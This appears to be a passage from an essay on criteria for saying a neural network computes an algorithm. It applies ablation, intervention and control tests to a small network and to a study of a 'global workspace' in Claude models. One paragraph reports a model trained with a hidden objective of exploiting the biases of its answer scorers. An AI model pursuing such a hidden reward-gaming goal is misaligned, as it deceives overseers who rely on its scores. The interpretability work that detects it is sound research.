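Researchers also need evidence that later layers read the same path that writes the variable, which would rule out the parasite features that Sutter and colleagues describe. They can check this by changing the input while holding the proposed variable at its old value. For example, changing 27 + 64 to 27 + 61 removes the need to carry. If they hold the model's real carry variable at "carry", the answer should be 98 instead of 88. If the model still answers 88, it either doesn't use this variable or has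 a backup. Passing this test would show which path the effect takes, but not what the variable represents.

The last test is whether the mapping predicts behaviour on inputs that the researchers didn't use to find it. Huang and colleagues' variables often passed this test. It guards against mappings that have memorised particular cases, but it can't replace the controls because a mapping that has itself learned the task could also pass.

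### How much the scores depend on the method

Hu and colleagues organise many of these distinctions into five principles. Researchers should treat their choice of what to study, such as neurons, features or circuits, as a hypothesis. They should distinguish information that is present from information that the network uses, causal relevance from causal role, and the roles of separate parts from how those parts are organised. They should also look for what stays the same across conditions, and reconsider their first choice if necessary. In some studies, a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant during training while the components that carried it out changed. The principles cover more than causal scrubbing or Palumbo and colleagues' axioms, but they don't provide a score or a pass mark.

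All five rest on a further principle, that every conclusion depends on how researchers made their measurements. In 2024, Joseph Miller and colleagues found that seemingly minor choices about how to ablate, or disable, the rest of a model can greatly change scores for how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Mechanistic Validity's *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, a guide to interpretability tests, warns that activation patching scores also depend on the choice of prompts. Without a random baseline, these scores don't show that an effect is specific to the part being tested.

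The thirteen-unit network shows how serious this can be. Suppose we want to know how much the network depends on the third and fourth units of its first hidden layer, which compare the second pair. We could set both units to zero, set each to its average over the sixteen inputs (0.25), or replace their activations with those from a randomly chosen input.

| Replacement for the two units | Right answers when the second pair matches | Right answers when the second pair differs |
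|---|---|---|
| zero | 100% | 0% |
| average | 0% | 100% |
| activations from a random input | 50% | 50% |

If we tested only inputs whose second pair matches, setting these units to zero would suggest that the network doesn't need them, while setting them to their average would suggest that it can't work without them. The rest of the network treats zero as a match, so zero isn't a neutral value. No input of 0s and 1s produces the average. Researchers should therefore try several kinds of ablation and consider how the rest of the network will treat each replacement.

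Different methods can also identify different parts as important. In *Much Easier Said than Done*, Hayne (2022) ablated groups of units in four image-recognition networks and found that the units probes identified as important were only weakly related to those whose removal damaged performance.

### The small network

We can test the claim that the thirteen-unit network itself carries out the two-comparison algorithm when its inputs are 0s and 1s. The allowed maps are weighted sums of the first hidden layer's activations, and an error is a wrong answer to the equality task. For each of the sixteen inputs, we can replace the two comparisons with those from any of the sixteen inputs, choosing each independently, which gives 4,096 joint interventions. The network gives the algorithm's answer in all of them, and also when we change only one comparison.

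For a random-network control, we can keep the connections from each pair of inputs to its two hidden units but draw each weight independently from a bell curve centred on zero. The probability that a weighted sum of the two units gives the comparison exactly is then 1 in 32, and the probability that this works for both pairs is 1 in 1,024.

Two faulty versions of the network can serve as controls that fail the task. If we set the weight from the fourth input to the fourth hidden unit to 0, interventions on the second comparison give the predicted answer 75% of the time. The misprinted version, with output weights of 0.99 instead of −0.99, also scores 75%, although its first layer makes both comparisons correctly. The version with the zeroed weight fails when the second comparison comes from an input ending in (0,1), and the misprinted version fails when both pairs differ. Researchers can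 therefore learn more from which interventions fail than from the score alone.

Counting the ones has already failed as an alternative explanation. Another procedure reads the objects in order and tracks only the parity of the ones, meaning whether their number so far is even. After two objects, the parity matches the result of the first comparison, so interventions on that variable can't distinguish the two procedures. After three objects, the parity depends on the third object. The hidden units can't contain this information, because they are in the same state whether the second pair is (0,0) or (1,1).

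The claim also passes the test of the path. When the input changes from (1,1,0,0) to (1,1,0,1), the answer changes only through the third and fourth hidden units, because it stays "yes" when both are held at zero. On new inputs, the algorithm predicts the network's answer for (5,3,7,7) but not for (0,1,0,1000), so the claim holds for 0s and 1s but not for numbers in general.

### A claim about Claude

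*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) claims that Anthropic's Claude models have a small set of internal representations that the models can report, hold in mind and reason with, alongside much more processing that they can't report. This is easier to check than most claims about large models. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. The researchers take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

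Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the residual stream would change the final layer at the same and later positions. They average the result over 1,000 passages of text to get a matrix J. To read an activation h, they calculate

```
lens(h) = softmax( W_U · norm(J h) )
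```

where norm rescales the result, W_U is the matrix that the model uses to score every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Every token has its own direction in the activations. What the researchers call the J-space consists of the states that a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, can combine to produce.

One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swap the spider direction for the ant direction, Claude's answer changes from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step like this, swaps gave the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

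| Condition | Does the paper report meeting it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of "computes" | partly | defines the workspace by its functions, but combines claims about steps and information |
| Object | yes | a linear map replaces later layers for reading, but interventions use Claude itself |
| Algorithm | partly | names intermediate steps for certain prompts, but has no rule for what enters the workspace |
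| Allowed maps | yes | one linear map per layer, calculated from general text |
| Inputs covered | partly | describes its test sets, but doesn't know how far the results extend |
| What counts as an error | partly | reasoning tasks have known answers, but there is no general standard for a wrong readout |
| Interventions | partly | swaps single concepts and suppresses ten directions at once, but doesn't systematically set several variables jointly |
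| Control networks | partly | no untrained network in the main text, but some comparisons with models that lack a trained-in objective |
| Rival explanations | partly | tests some, and leaves others open |
| Path from writing to reading | partly | strong evidence about reading, little about how content enters |
| New inputs | partly | the lens works on tasks it wasn't fitted to, but can't predict which tasks need the workspace |

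The researchers obtained their maps without adjusting the lens to make the spider swap work, whereas distributed alignment search would have done so. This is a strength because it makes a parasite feature harder to produce by accident. They also tested the rival explanation that the ant direction contains some of the direction for "6". If it did, swapping the animals should take effect at the same depth as swapping the answers, but it took effect about 17% earlier in the model's layers.

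The best evidence about the path comes from representations that Gurnee and colleagues found without the lens. They took the average activations for an intermediate concept and separated the part inside the J-space from the rest. The J-space part typically explained only 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for swapping the rest. This difference is not very surprising, since the lens picks out directions that affect the output. But when the researchers swapped the rest while holding the J-space part at its original value, the success rate fell from 28% to 6%, so most of that swap's effect must have passed through the J-space.

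A word in the readout doesn't show that Claude is using the concept for its current task. When Claude read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whatever the task. When Claude was asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But Claude still continued the passage in fluent Spanish after the same swap, so that task didn't depend on the word.

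Some failures are harder to interpret. Swapping one country for another gave the predicted capital, language or other fact in 42 of 48 trials, but similar swaps of number words never worked at normal strength. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Claude may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or that the lens has the wrong directions for them. The lens also only has directions for single tokens, so it can show "black" but not "blackmail".

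An untrained network would be a useful control mainly for the readouts. It would be little use for testing the swaps, because it couldn't answer the question about spiders. The researchers made a similar comparison when they studied a model trained to have a hidden objective, which was to exploit the biases of the systems that score its answers. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in this model's readouts even on unrelated questions, but never in the readouts of a model without the objective. This supports a link between the words and the training, but not the wider claim about a workspace.

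In the paper, suppressing the ten most active J-space directions at each position nearly eliminated correct answers on prompts with a hidden intermediate step, and badly damaged tasks such as translation and writing sonnets. But scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, hardly changed, and performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when Claude could write out its working. The results therefore show that this intervention impairs certain tasks. They don't support the stronger claim in Anthropic's own summary, that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" when researchers prevented it from using the J-space.

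### What each view would still ask for

An observer-relativist could accept all eleven conditions as good practice, and the six things to specify make the observer's choices explicit. But Searle would deny that passing the tests makes anything a computation independently of those choices. Preston would ask who assigned values to the states. In Claude, engineers decided which output stands for the word "spider", but researchers later assigned the word to a direction in the middle layers by tracing the direction's average effect on the output.

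A causal theorist would care most about the algorithm, the map and the interventions. Geiger and colleagues would treat simple maps and success on new inputs as signs of a good explanation, not as requirements for implementation. On their definition, a claim could fail the random-network control and still be true. Chalmers would require a separate part for each variable, which the lens doesn't provide. It has more directions than the residual stream has dimensions, so the directions can't all vary independently. He could still accept a claim about a few concepts at a time if researchers found a separate part for each.

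A semantic theorist would agree that researchers need to specify what counts as an error, and could add Harding's conditions for representation. The theorist would also want a reason to think a state is about one thing rather than another. None of the tests on the thirteen-unit network shows whether its inputs are faces or light switches. In Claude, the spider direction is identified by its tendency to make the model say "spider", which links it to a word but not yet to an animal. The swaps provide further evidence, because Claude gives China's capital, language and continent after the researchers replace France with China. The new state therefore has many of the consequences that a thought about China should have. A semantic theorist who requires a connection to the world would still ask what links that state to the country itself.
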